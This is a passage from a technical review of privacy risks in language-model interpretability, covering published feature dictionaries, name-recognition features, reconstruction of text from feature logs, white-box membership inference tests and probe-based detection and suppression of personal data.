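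Participants said that 87% of the outputs did not violate their privacy, though 72% of participants wanted to be able to correct or erase what the model generated about them. They mostly tested harmless traits such as hair colour. In an earlier survey, people were most concerned about their phone number, medical conditions and place of residence, but fewer than 3% of those who used the tool tested their phone number or a medical condition. The audit therefore offers little evidence about the data that people most want to protect.

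## What feature dictionaries reveal about the people in their data

A feature dictionary consists of numbers, but researchers usually publish it with examples of the text that activates each feature, and real people wrote that text. In at least one case, the examples come from users' conversations with chatbots. Some features activate when the model recognises a name, though this is poor evidence that a particular person was in the training data. Someone who sees which features a message activates can also infer some of its content, and possibly much of its wording.

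### Examples published with features

To find out what a feature represents, researchers run the model on a sample of text, record how strongly the feature responds to each token and read the passages with the strongest responses. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, displays such passages for dozens of dictionaries. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, each feature has its own page, often with a short description that a language model wrote from the top examples. Anyone can download the data behind a page or enter their own text to see whether the feature responds. Visitors can also search more than 50 million features and other vectors, either by description or by entering text to see which features it activates most.

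Neuronpedia's text samples are small. For Llama Scope, a set of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, Neuronpedia used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens from SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens. That is about 3.1 million tokens, or one in 200,000, so most people whose writing is in SlimPajama will not find it on Neuronpedia. For a GPT-2 dictionary, the passages came from OpenWebText, another public collection.

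The rarer a feature is, the more likely its page is to show any given passage in the sample that activates it. One Llama Scope feature, which responds to phrases that introduce an example, is active on 0.012% of tokens, or about 380 in the sample, and the strongest of these are enough to fill the page. A feature active on one token in a million would have about three, so its page could show every passage in the sample on its subject. If the subject is a rare disease, those passages may well include a patient's own account, and 128 tokens can hold a name, a diagnosis and a town.

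Most of this text was public already, which limits the added risk. But the site sorts it by subject, so someone looking for people who wrote about a debt or an abortion no longer has to search the whole collection. A page may also keep a passage after the collection's publisher has removed the original. The added risk would be much greater if a company published examples from its own users' private conversations.

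### Dictionaries trained on chat logs

Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained feature dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. It released both dictionaries openly in January 2025 (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). According to Neuronpedia, its feature pages for the 70B dictionary draw on 10,000 passages of 128 tokens from the same conversations. Goodfire closed its demo in February 2026, but Neuronpedia still lists the 70B dictionary.

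*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from its smaller dictionary and 3.5% from its larger one. The removed features included some that never activated and some that were harmful, most of which related to graphic descriptions of crimes. Neither this post nor Goodfire's model card for the larger dictionary mentions a filter for personal data.

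Removing features would be a weak way to hide a passage. According to the model card, about 121 features are active on each token, so a passage of 128 tokens produces around 15,000 activations, any of which might be strong enough to put the passage on a feature's page. Users' privacy therefore depends on how thoroughly personal details were removed from the conversations before Goodfire used them.

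*Privacy in the Era of Large Language Models* (More, 2025) reports that over 70% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection, contained sensitive information. Personal details turned up even in requests to translate a text or edit code. Detection tools often failed on medical histories and job applications, probably because these can be sensitive even without a name or a number. The 70% figure calls for some caution, because GPT-4 assigned the labels for sensitive topics and a sensitive conversation doesn't necessarily identify anyone. The figure may also be different for LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection.

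Before printing example conversations in the thesis, More altered the names and other identifying details. A system that automatically displays the strongest responses won't alter these details unless someone adds that step.

Users may struggle to learn whether a dictionary contains their conversations. For one dictionary of Qwen2.5-7B features, Neuronpedia gives the source of the examples only as "Various". Users also cannot tell from the type of model. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes versions of every dictionary fine-tuned for chat models, but a developer could make these from either synthetic or real conversations.

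### Features that recognise a name

A dictionary has too few features for most people to have their own. The Qwen2.5-7B dictionary has 131,072 features to cover everything from grammar to chemistry. A celebrity may have a feature, but a private person's name will probably activate a mixture of general features, such as the name-prefix features Goodfire found in its larger dictionary.

Some general features do respond to whether the model recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found them by asking Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, such as a player's birthplace and date of birth, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out the cases in between. They then scored every feature by its response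 to the last token of the name:

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A feature that is active for 80% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7. Ferrando and colleagues wanted features that worked for all four types of entity, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four. The top-ranked "known" feature responds to "Michael Jordan", and the top-ranked "unknown" feature responds to "Michael Joordan". They found almost no correlation between the features and the probability the model gave each token, which suggests that the features don't only measure how predictable the letters of a name are.

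In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the test on 800 entities they had not used to choose the features. The AUC was 0.87 for the "known" feature and 0.75 for the "unknown" one. Both are well above chance, but the "unknown" feature still scores an unknown entity lower than a known one in about a quarter of pairs.

The features seem to have much less influence on the model than the original experiments suggested. Ferrando and colleagues made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question about unknown entities by steering with the "unknown" feature. When Che and Li did this, the share of questions the model declined rose from 33% to 79%. But the steering pushed the feature beyond any value it reached on their unaltered questions. When they set it to a high value within the normal range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

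An observer can use a feature to tell whether a model recognises someone as long as the feature correlates with recognition. Whether the feature influences the model's output matters more for defences. Suppressing the "known" feature would probably not stop the model from giving facts about a person.

### Does recognition show that a person was in the training data?

In these experiments, recognition means that the model can answer questions about an entity. Ferrando and colleagues did not check whether the name was in the training data. A name can be in the data without the model being able to answer questions about the entity, and the reverse is also possible.

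A model's failure to recognize a rare name doesn't show that the person's data was left out of its training set. When asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma 2 2B answered Berlin, and Ferrando and colleagues list him as unknown to the model. But they took their players from Wikidata, so at least one public record of him exists, and the model may have seen his name in training without learning anything about him. The same would be true of a private person whose name appears once, on a running club's website.

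A clear internal representation of a rare name does not show that the name was in the training data. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) got models to write out multi-token names from their activations, including names that had not appeared in training.

When people share a name, the "known" feature may activate for the wrong person. A plumber called Michael Jordan would presumably activate it because of the basketball player. It is also easy to mislabel a real person's name as unknown. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses recognition features in a method for removing knowledge, and gives the computer-generated name "Jaime Vasquez" as an example of an unknown entity. Many real people must have that name, and some of them may be in the training data.

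Context helps a model tell namesakes apart, but not reliably. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) measured how well the activations of five models grouped mentions of the same entity and separated mentions of different ones. On measures similar to precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.9.

The "known" feature can also respond differently to two names for the same entity. Che and Li asked questions about 500 entities using either a common name or a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" or "BFP4F" for the video game. The common name produced a stronger response from the feature and raised the accuracy of the answers by 11 percentage points. The feature could likewise respond differently to each name of a person who has changed their surname or writes online under a nickname.

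The test is most reliable for celebrities, for whom the feature will usually be right, but an observer learns nothing new from it because nobody doubts that LeBron James is in the training data of a large language model.

Ferrando and colleagues used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, which the models should not have known. Their results give a rough idea of how much recognition should change an observer's beliefs.

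| Share of new songs that activated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "known" feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| The "unknown" feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

Suppose the same false-positive rates apply to people, and an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain person was in Gemma 2 9B's training data. Even if the "known" feature responded to everybody in the data, a response would multiply the odds by at most 1 / 0.22, or about 4.5. This would raise the probability from 10% to about 34%. With Gemma 2 2B, it could rise to 65%. The true false-positive rates may be lower, because songs often reuse common phrases and some of the new titles may have been in the training data anyway.

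A proper test needs a model whose training data researchers can inspect. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a set of models and a training corpus in which every mention of an entity is labelled. Researchers could use it to check how often a name must appear before a recognition feature responds to it. Even a perfect recognition feature would show only that a name appeared somewhere in the data. Testing whether the data included a particular document requires other methods.

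### The active features as a record of the text

A dictionary also converts every new text into lists of the features active on each token. An operator might store these lists to monitor how people use a model, because they are shorter than full activations and easier to read. Logging only which features were active, without their values, might look like a further protection.

For images, discarding all but the largest activations offers hardly any protection. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, Hoefler and colleagues kept the largest 5% of an image classifier's activations and trained a decoder to reconstruct the pictures from them. They scored each reconstruction's similarity to the original, with 1 meaning identical.

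| What the decoder received | Similarity |
|---|---|
| The full activation | 0.559 |
| The largest 5%, with positions and values | 0.435 |
| Positions only | 0.428 |
| The values, moved to random positions | 0.145 |
| Random positions only | 0.142 |

The attack worked almost as well without the values, which were useless without their positions. Hoefler and colleagues also used the positions to identify people. They reconstructed photographs of 211 people who were not in the decoder's training data, then used face recognition to try to match each reconstruction to a different photograph of the same person. The first match was correct 20.8% of the time, about 44 times the rate expected by chance.

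This result depends partly on the data being images. Each entry in the classifier's activation corresponds to a place in the picture, so the positions form a rough outline of what was there. When Hoefler and colleagues rearranged blocks of positions, the similarity dropped to 0.295. The entries in a feature dictionary have no such layout, and their numbering is arbitrary.

Features do have meanings, however, which may make them easier to exploit. Even without a decoder, a reader can learn a good deal about a conversation from a log that lists features for chemotherapy, childcare and fear of dismissal. The lists also have room to encode the wording. In the system that Huang and colleagues built, each token activates 16 concepts out of 32,768. There are about 2¹⁹⁶ ways to choose them, so the choice can carry up to 196 bits, and 17 bits are enough to identify a token in Llama's vocabulary. The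 actual lists could carry far less than this upper limit.

The closest evidence from text comes from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder on 100 million tokens to reconstruct text from the choice of experts alone. On web passages of 32 tokens, it identified 91.2% of the tokens correctly, and the right token was in its top ten guesses for 94.8%. A simpler decoder that did not use the whole sequence identified 63.1%. Adding noise made the reconstructions worse but didn't prevent them.

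Like a list of active features, an expert selection records which units responded but not how strongly. But the model itself selects the experts, whereas a sparse autoencoder is separate from the model and only approximates its activations. Neither study tested a sparse autoencoder on text, and there seems to be no published attempt to reconstruct a message from its active features alone. Such an attempt could plausibly recover something between a list of topics and nearly the full text, probably depending on how many features each token activates.

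A log that also keeps the feature values is riskier. An attacker could use them to rebuild an approximate activation, then apply the inversion methods that work on ordinary activations. The reconstruction error might cause a search that needs a close match to fail, though a trained inverter may still work.

An attacker with the weights and the dictionary could also try each possible token and compare the features it activates with those in the log. No theorem guarantees that this will work, because the proof that different prompts give different activations does not cover a step that sets most entries to zero. The equivalent attack on images, which searched for a picture that would produce the recorded positions, reached a similarity of only 0.059, while the trained decoder reached 0.173 with 100 sample images and 0.428 with the full set. An operator who tests a feature log with only one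 kind of attack could wrongly conclude that it is safe, as with the noise defences for ordinary activations.

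## Testing whether a text was in the training data

A membership test checks whether a particular text was in a model's training data, and it can succeed even if the model would never reproduce the text. In theory, someone who can read the weights should be able to run a better test than someone who sees only the outputs, but there is no convincing evidence of this yet for language models. Researchers have reported nearly perfect tests based on activations and attention, but differences between the texts they compared could explain most of those results. When the texts are more alike, the AUC usually drops to about 0.6 or less, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

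### When membership matters

Suppose an addiction clinic fine-tunes a model on its patients' messages, and an employer has a copy of an employee's message that reads "Could we move my appointment to Thursday?" The message is harmless by itself, but if the employer can show that it was in the clinic's training data, the employer learns that the employee is a patient there. The same finding about a general-purpose chatbot would reveal almost nothing, because its training data covers a wide range of subjects and comes from millions of writers.

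The tester must already have the text, which limits the harm. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, consider membership alone a minor privacy risk in most cases. Auditors use membership tests mainly as a proxy for more serious leaks, since a model that reveals which records it trained on may also leak their contents.

Membership tests can also help the person whose data is in question. A blogger who suspects that a company trained on her posts has few other ways to check. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) cites copyright cases such as the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The two uses require different levels of certainty, since an employer might act on a suspicion, but a court would want strong evidence that a positive result was not a false alarm.

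### Whether the loss is enough

Researchers disagree about whether white-box access improves the best possible test of whether a text was in the training data. It cannot make that test worse, because anyone with the weights can also compute the outputs. The simplest black-box signal is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text and tends to be lower for texts it has trained on. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) proved in *White-box vs Black-box* that, under certain assumptions, the loss is all a tester needs from the model.

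Their proof treats training as random, since the same data can produce different weights depending, for example, on the order in which the model sees it. They assume that the probability of ending up with weights θ is

P(θ | training set) ∝ exp(−(1/T) Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ))

where ℓ(θ, zᵢ) is the loss on training item zᵢ, and the temperature T reflects how random the training is. Under this assumption, any two sets of weights with the same total loss are equally probable.

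Adding a candidate text z to the training set multiplies the right-hand side by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T). The terms for the other items are the same with or without z, so they cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities:

P(θ | z included) / P(θ | z left out) = exp((τ − ℓ(θ, z)) / T)

Here τ comes from rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. It is roughly the typical loss on z for models that were not trained on it. The ratio depends on the weights only through the loss on z, so a tester who knows that loss gains nothing from seeing the weights.

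For example, suppose the tester starts with even odds, T is 0.5, and models that never saw the text typically have a loss of 3. If this model's loss is 2, the ratio is exp(2), or about 7.4, and the probability of membership rises from 50% to 88%. If the text is so ordinary that other models also have a loss of 2, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. A low loss is therefore evidence of membership only if it is lower than expected for that text. In practice, the tester has to estimate τ, usually by training other models, and average over the unknown contents of the rest of the training set.

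Suri and colleagues dispute the starting assumption that training follows the formula for P(θ). The formula describes training in which the steps shrink towards zero and the noise has a carefully chosen form. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. SGD uses a small random batch of data to estimate which way to change the weights, then takes a step of a fixed, often large, size. With SGD, two sets of weights with the same loss are no longer equally probable.

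For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and a total loss of 50a² + 0.5b². The minimum is at (0, 0), and the loss is much steeper along a than along b. The points (0.1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a loss of 0.5, so Sablayrolles and colleagues' formula makes them equally probable. Under SGD, however, the random error in each step is also larger in the steep direction, which roughly offsets the stronger pull back to the minimum. The weights therefore spread about equally far in both directions and are much more likely to be near (0.1, 0) than near (0, 1), which is ten times farther from the minimum. A tester who sees only the loss cannot tell the two points apart.

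With this correction, the other terms no longer cancel, and the best test includes quantities that only someone with the weights can compute. The main one is

d = H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the candidate's loss, and H is a matrix that describes how steeply the total loss curves in each direction. The vector d estimates how training on the candidate would shift the weights. The test uses the length of d and how well it lines up with the corresponding vector for the rest of the training data.

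This proof assumes that training has settled near a minimum where the loss is roughly quadratic, and that removing one item doesn't change the minimum loss or the curvature. Suri and colleagues expect the second assumption to hold for large datasets unless the item is an outlier. But outliers are often the texts that models memorize most, so the theory may be least accurate for the people most at risk. Neither theorem exactly describes large language models, because they usually train with an optimiser other than plain SGD and may process most texts only once.

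Suri and colleagues turned their result into a test called the Inverse Hessian Attack and tried it on very small networks. They compared it with LiRA, a strong black-box method that compares the model's loss on an item with the losses of many other models trained with and without that item. On shopping records, the new attack had an AUC of 0.703, compared with 0.644 for LiRA and 0.531 for the loss alone. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 7.5% of the training records and LiRA found 1%. The new attack had a slightly higher AUC than LiRA on images of clothing (0.594 to 0.578), but a lower one on handwritten digits (0.542 to 0.568).

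The new attack also uses every other record in the training set, an advantage unrelated to the weights. To check how much this mattered, Suri and colleagues gave a black-box attack the same information. On a smaller set of shopping records, the black-box attack scored 0.737 and theirs scored 0.791, so access to the weights seemed to help. But their attack became much worse without the other training records.

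This makes the attack more useful to a developer auditing its own model than to an outsider. It is also currently impractical for language models. The matrix H has one entry for every pair of weights, or 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. Approximations avoid storing the whole matrix, but one took 85 seconds per record even on a tiny network. Suri and colleagues also prove only that the best white-box test outperforms the best black-box one, not by how much, and the advantage could be small.

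### Probing each layer for membership

A tester may not need the full weights, since some explanations of a model's decisions can also reveal membership. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021) studied explanations that show how much each part of an input influenced a decision, and found that those computed from gradients could leak whether the input was in the training set. The paper concerned classifiers, while the more recent attacks on language models read activations or attention directly.

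*LUMIA* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2024) tested whether probes could detect if a text was in a model's training data, using models whose training data is public. For each layer, it averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text and trained a small classifier to separate texts in the training data from texts outside it. It trained the classifiers on 80% of the texts, tested them on the rest, and reported results for the layer with the highest AUC. On average, the AUC was 15.7% higher than for earlier methods. It exceeded 0.6 in 65% of the tests on text, compared with 44.5% for the earlier methods.

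But a probe trained on labelled texts will learn any difference between the two groups, even one unrelated to memory. Activations preserve most of the text, as the inversion attacks show. In several of the datasets, the members date from before a certain cutoff and the non-members from after it, so a probe could succeed by recognising older writing. Blind baselines measure how well the two groups can be told apart from the text alone. The table compares the probes' AUC with blind-baseline scores from earlier work by Das and colleagues.

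| Dataset | Text alone | LUMIA |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.987 | 0.99 |
| Gutenberg books | 0.964 | 0.98 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | 0.799 | 0.93 |
| Temporal arXiv | 0.756 | 0.86 |
| arXiv, one month | 0.684 | 0.93 |

Many papers compare membership tests on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages. A classifier with no access to the model labels nearly all of the passages correctly, so LUMIA's score of 0.99 is almost no evidence of memorization. The test set also had only about 100 passages, far too few for a difference of 0.003 to be meaningful.

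In the last three rows, the probes did much better than the text-only classifiers. The extra accuracy could come from memorization, or from the model's activations being a better guide to a text's age than the simple features those classifiers use. To tell which, researchers could train the same probe on the activations of a similar model that had seen neither group of texts. Any accuracy that remained would have to come from the text.

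Mimir, another dataset, avoids the date problem by taking both members and non-members from the Pile, the collection the tested models were trained on. It comes in versions that differ in how many word sequences the non-members may share with the training data. The table gives results for Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on the versions with the most and the least overlap. The output-based score is the best of four standard tests that use token probabilities.

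| Source | Most overlap: outputs | Most overlap: LUMIA | Least overlap: outputs | Least overlap: LUMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.578 | 0.570 | 0.677 | 0.690 |
| GitHub code | 0.690 | 0.770 | 0.908 | 0.930 |
| PubMed | 0.559 | 0.580 | 0.792 | 0.980 |
| Web pages | 0.582 | 0.600 | 0.644 | 0.660 |
| arXiv | 0.555 | 0.577 | 0.787 | 0.800 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.514 | 0.600 | 0.927 | 0.950 |
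| Hacker News | 0.549 | 0.584 | 0.604 | 0.690 |

Both halves of the table use the same model and training data, so the higher scores on the right must come from choosing non-members that look less like the training data. For PubMed, this choice alone raises the probe's AUC from 0.58 to 0.98.

On the left, where the comparison is fairest, the probes typically beat the best output-based test by about 0.02. Each test split had 200 members and 200 non-members, so an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues averaged three splits, which reduces this error, but they also picked the best of dozens of layers, apparently using the same texts they report the score for. Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result. The gains on code and mathematics are larger, at 0.08 and 0.086, and harder to attribute to chance. But without a blind baseline for those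 texts, they are not clear evidence of memorization.

Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues also tested a model that handles images as well as text, and the AUC was above 0.6 in 86% of cases. The AUC reached 0.99 on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures. They took members from each dataset's training split and non-members from its validation and test splits, and found no important differences between the two groups' images. But their image measures could not detect differences in the wording of the questions. On the only dataset without real images, the best AUC was 0.57.

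### Attention patterns and gradient steps

The same problem affects two newer attacks with even higher scores. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) measures how attention patterns change from layer to layer, and how they shift when tokens are deleted or replaced, or when unrelated text is put in front. A classifier trained on known members and non-members then combines these measurements.

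On WikiMIA passages of 32 tokens, the classifier's AUC was between 0.976 and 0.997 for five models. With one version of Llama, it found 87.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the best earlier attack found 13.3%. Few reported membership tests on language models have done so well at a low false-positive rate. But text-only classifiers score 0.987 on WikiMIA, so a classifier that had learned only to tell a passage's age could do about as well.

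Zaree and colleagues' attention-based attack on a Pythia model of 6.9 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.97 for PubMed and almost exactly 1 for code and mathematics on Mimir. They probably used a version of Mimir with little overlap between the training texts and the other texts. A simple attack based on the model's token probabilities scored 0.88 on code and 0.86 on mathematics in their tests. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues report 0.88 and 0.92 for an equivalent attack on the version with the least overlap, but only 0.68 and 0.49 on the version with the most. The attention-based attack scored lower on web pages (0.71) and Hacker News (0.72), where differences between the two sets of texts seem to help less.

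Zaree and colleagues also tested Pythia models whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. Deduplication should reduce memorization, but the AUC changed by no more than 0.03, and they conclude that deduplication is a weak defence. However, the AUC would also change little if the classifier was mostly detecting differences in the text, which deduplication does not change, or if few of the tested passages had duplicates.

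Their explanation of the signal is also inconsistent. At one point they argue that attention shifts more for members when the text changes, because the model has not memorized the altered text. Later they write that attention is more stable for members. A trained classifier can use a difference in either direction, so it could work even if neither explanation is right.

Ranjan and colleagues' G-Drift briefly changes the model. It makes one small update to the weights that raises the loss on the candidate text, as if to make the model forget it, then measures how far the activations and outputs move. Ranjan and colleagues expect the model to respond differently to a memorized text than to a new one. A simple classifier uses seven measurements, three from before the update and four from after it. Across three models and three sets of questions and answers, the AUC ranged from 0.90 to 0.9998.

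Two design choices make these scores hard to apply to ordinary training data. First, Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the members to make it memorize them, so the scores are weak evidence about a text that a model saw once among trillions of tokens. Second, their non-members were either facts from after the model's original training or questions with wrong answers. If "The capital of France is Paris" is a member and the same sentence with "Lyon" is not, any competent model will assign the first a higher probability, whether or not it was in the fine-tuning data. Running the same test on the models before fine-tuning would show how much of the score comes from general knowledge.

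The update seems to contribute little. When Ranjan and colleagues dropped all four measurements taken after it, the AUC on WikiMIA questions fell only from 0.960 to 0.950 for Llama, and by about 0.01 for the other two models. Most of the information was therefore available from measurements of the unaltered model, including its loss.

### Probes under stricter controls

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, use a better standard, counting a probe as informative only if it outperforms a blind baseline and its accuracy drops to chance when they shuffle the membership labels. They tested linear probes on Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published the data used in post-training, the later stage that turns a language model into an assistant. The member texts came from two collections in this data, and the non-member texts came from the same collections but were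 held out of training.

The best AUC was 0.553 for Aya, a multilingual set of instructions, and 0.605 for WildChat. The WildChat result matters more for privacy because that dataset contains real people's conversations with chatbots. The same kind of probe reached 0.78 on a harder version of WikiMIA, but the texts in the training data and those outside it still differ by date in that version. Dai and colleagues state that the WikiMIA probe clearly beat the blind baseline, but they do not say this about Aya or WildChat. Even the modest scores on those two datasets may therefore partly reflect differences between the texts rather than whether they were in the training data.

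In August 2026, Braun published a protocol for testing membership probes under controls. The results were inconclusive, so they are not evidence for or against the probes.

Another experiment by Dai and colleagues suggests why internal access may add little. They fine-tuned a model on some mathematics problems and left out others, then compared how well the model and a separate probe on its activations could predict the written solutions to each group. In the deep layers, the advantage for problems used in training was 0.182 nats (a unit of information) in the model's own predictions but only 0.042 in what the probe could decode. If most of the effect of training on a text shows up in the model's predictions, someone who can see token probabilities already has most of the evidence.

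They also tried to make membership easier to detect without further training by steering the model with the average difference between member and non-member activations. Adding this vector at one layer gave an AUC of 0.56, which was not a significant improvement, and adding it at four layers gave 0.60.

### What output-based tests achieve

Tests that use only a model's outputs are a demanding comparison for probes because they need no internal access, though they are not very accurate. On OLMo-Detect, a testbed for detecting training data, the best AUC was 0.68. Banaei and colleagues (October 2026) used coin flips to choose which texts entered the training data, so the included and excluded texts differed in date, subject and style only by chance. A test that succeeds on these texts must therefore be detecting an effect of training. Their AUC was 0.767.

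That would be a respectable score for sorting texts in bulk, but it is poor evidence about any one of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test caught only 3.8% of the members. If half of 1,000 candidate texts are members, the test correctly flags 19 and wrongly flags 5, so the share of flags that are correct is

19 / (19 + 5) ≈ 79%

If one candidate text in a hundred was in the training data, a batch of 10,000 contains 100 members. The test flags about 4 of them and 99 non-members, so fewer than 4% of its flags are correct. An employer who tested many messages against the clinic's model would mostly accuse the wrong people.

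A negative result is even weaker evidence. The test misses 96% of the texts that were in the training data, so a text with a 50% chance of having been included still has a 49% chance after the test fails to flag it. A company could not use such a result to show that it had left someone's writing out of its training data.

However, evidence accumulates across texts. Banaei and colleagues found that 13 matched pairs were enough to reach a conclusion about a whole collection. To see how so few could be enough, suppose each pair consists of a text from the collection and a comparable text that was certainly not used in training. With an AUC of 0.767, if the model trained on the collection, the collection's text should score higher in about 10 of the 13 pairs on average, and in 10 or more about 64% of the time. If the model did not train on it, 10 or more would occur only 4.6% of the time. A test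 that also considered the size of each difference could do better.

Membership testing therefore works better for a newspaper with a large archive than for someone with a single post. The blogger could compare her published posts with unpublished drafts, but if the drafts are rougher, the test may detect that difference rather than membership. Having more texts can also make the test a greater threat to privacy. An employer with 13 of a patient's messages to the clinic and suitable comparison texts could learn much more than from one message.

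Detection also depends on how often the model saw a text, and for what purpose. In Dai and colleagues' experiment with 64 mathematics problems in the training data and 64 left out, a test based on the loss scored 0.49 before fine-tuning. The score rose to 0.66 after one pass through the solutions and to 0.91 after two. Repetition may partly explain why membership tests work so well on image classifiers, which often see each picture many times. In one test by Sablayrolles and colleagues, a classifier had trained on each image 90 times, and comparing the loss with a single threshold identified members with 90% accuracy. When the developers randomly flipped and cropped the images during training, the accuracy fell to 68%.

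Some types of training can hide membership from a loss test. Dai and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of problems with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and never used the written solutions. The loss test stayed at 0.49, as if the model had never trained on the problems. But the model now solved 17% of attempts at the problems it had trained on and 9% of attempts at the others. Before training, the two rates were almost equal. A person whose text was used in such training could therefore get a negative result from a loss test even though the text had changed the model's behaviour.

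A coin-flip experiment would also be the best way to measure what internal access adds, because researchers could run a probe and an output-based test on the same texts without other differences affecting the results. LUMIA, AttenMIA and G-Drift were all tested on other datasets. Dai and colleagues came closest by training probes on models fine-tuned with randomly chosen problems, but they report that the probes gave only limited resolution of the effects of membership. The paired models that Wei and colleagues built to study memorization would also be suitable. Until someone publishes such a comparison, a high AUC from a probe should not count as proof that a person's text was in the training data.

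## Using interpretability to find and remove personal data

Developers can also use interpretability tools to protect privacy. Probes can detect names and addresses in users' messages with little computation, though a classifier run directly on the text performs about as well. Other methods sharply reduce the number of memorized names or email addresses that someone can extract from a model through prompting alone. There is much weaker evidence that these methods delete the data from the model, so they may offer little protection against an attacker who has the weights.

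### Detecting personal data in messages

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to filter personal data out of messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the detector the two companies built in 2025. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, runs on each message alongside the main one. A probe on its activations then labels every token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

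Goodfire compared probes on raw activations with probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder. It also tested probes that use attention to combine information across tokens, and DeBERTa, a much smaller language model fine-tuned to do the task from the text. Goodfire trained only on synthetic messages in English and Japanese to avoid using real users' data. Rakuten's real messages varied more in format and length, and the feature-based probes held up much better on them than the probes on raw activations.

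DeBERTa did as well as the feature-based probes at marking the exact boundaries of each personal detail, and better when finding at least half of a detail was enough. Detection therefore did not require access to a model's internals. Goodfire argues for probes on the grounds that a company already running the second model can add another one with almost no extra computation. Adding a probe for users' income or health would also take little computation.

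The feature-based probe reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same model to find the personal data. The gap is probably due more to training than to internal access, because the probe had learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had not. Larger models used as judges were about as accurate as the probe, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much to run and Claude Opus 4.1 500 times as much.

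Goodfire is reporting on its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat the test on Rakuten's private messages. Most earlier studies found no advantage in using features instead of raw activations, and Goodfire found none on English-only data. A filter that caught 96% of personal details would still miss 4,000 a day at a service that received 100,000. Goodfire's filter also looks for only four kinds of detail, so it would miss a message about chemotherapy that contained no name.

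### Suppressing email addresses

Filtering incoming messages does not protect people whose data a model has already memorized. In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) tried to stop Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, both fine-tuned on the Enron emails, from giving out email addresses.

They first trained a probe at each layer to tell texts with email addresses from texts without them. The probe at layer 9 of Gemma scored highest, at 94.7%, but the probes at every layer scored above 91%, so the score alone was a weak reason to choose layer 9. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on that layer, keeping the 512 strongest for each token. Rebuilding the activations from these features left the leakage rate unchanged, which suggests that the features preserved whatever the model used to recall addresses.

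To find the features to suppress, Frikha and colleagues ran the model on 1,538 Enron texts and ranked the features by how strongly they responded from the start of an email address onwards. They then either set the top features to zero or steered the feature values away from email addresses with a negative strength α. The steering direction came from a probe's weights or from the average difference between texts with and without addresses. They intervened only on the latest token at each generation step, to limit harm to the model's overall performance.

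The table gives results for Gemma. Leakage is the share of prompts that produced the right address, and the score is the average accuracy on three sets of general-knowledge and science questions. The last two columns show the results when Frikha and colleagues made the same kind of change directly to the activation, without the dictionary.

| Change | Leakage, features | Score, features | Leakage, raw activation | Score, raw activation |
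|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.52 | 5.15% | 58.77 |
| Top 1,000 entries set to zero | 0.03% | 58.25 | 2.83% | 58.07 |
| Top 2,000 entries set to zero | 0.01% | 58.05 | 0.01% | 55.40 |
| Steering by probe on top entries, α = −300 | 0.00% | 58.19 | 0.03% | 58.07 |
| Steering by average difference, α = −200 | 0.00% | 56.60 | 0.00% | 57.25 |

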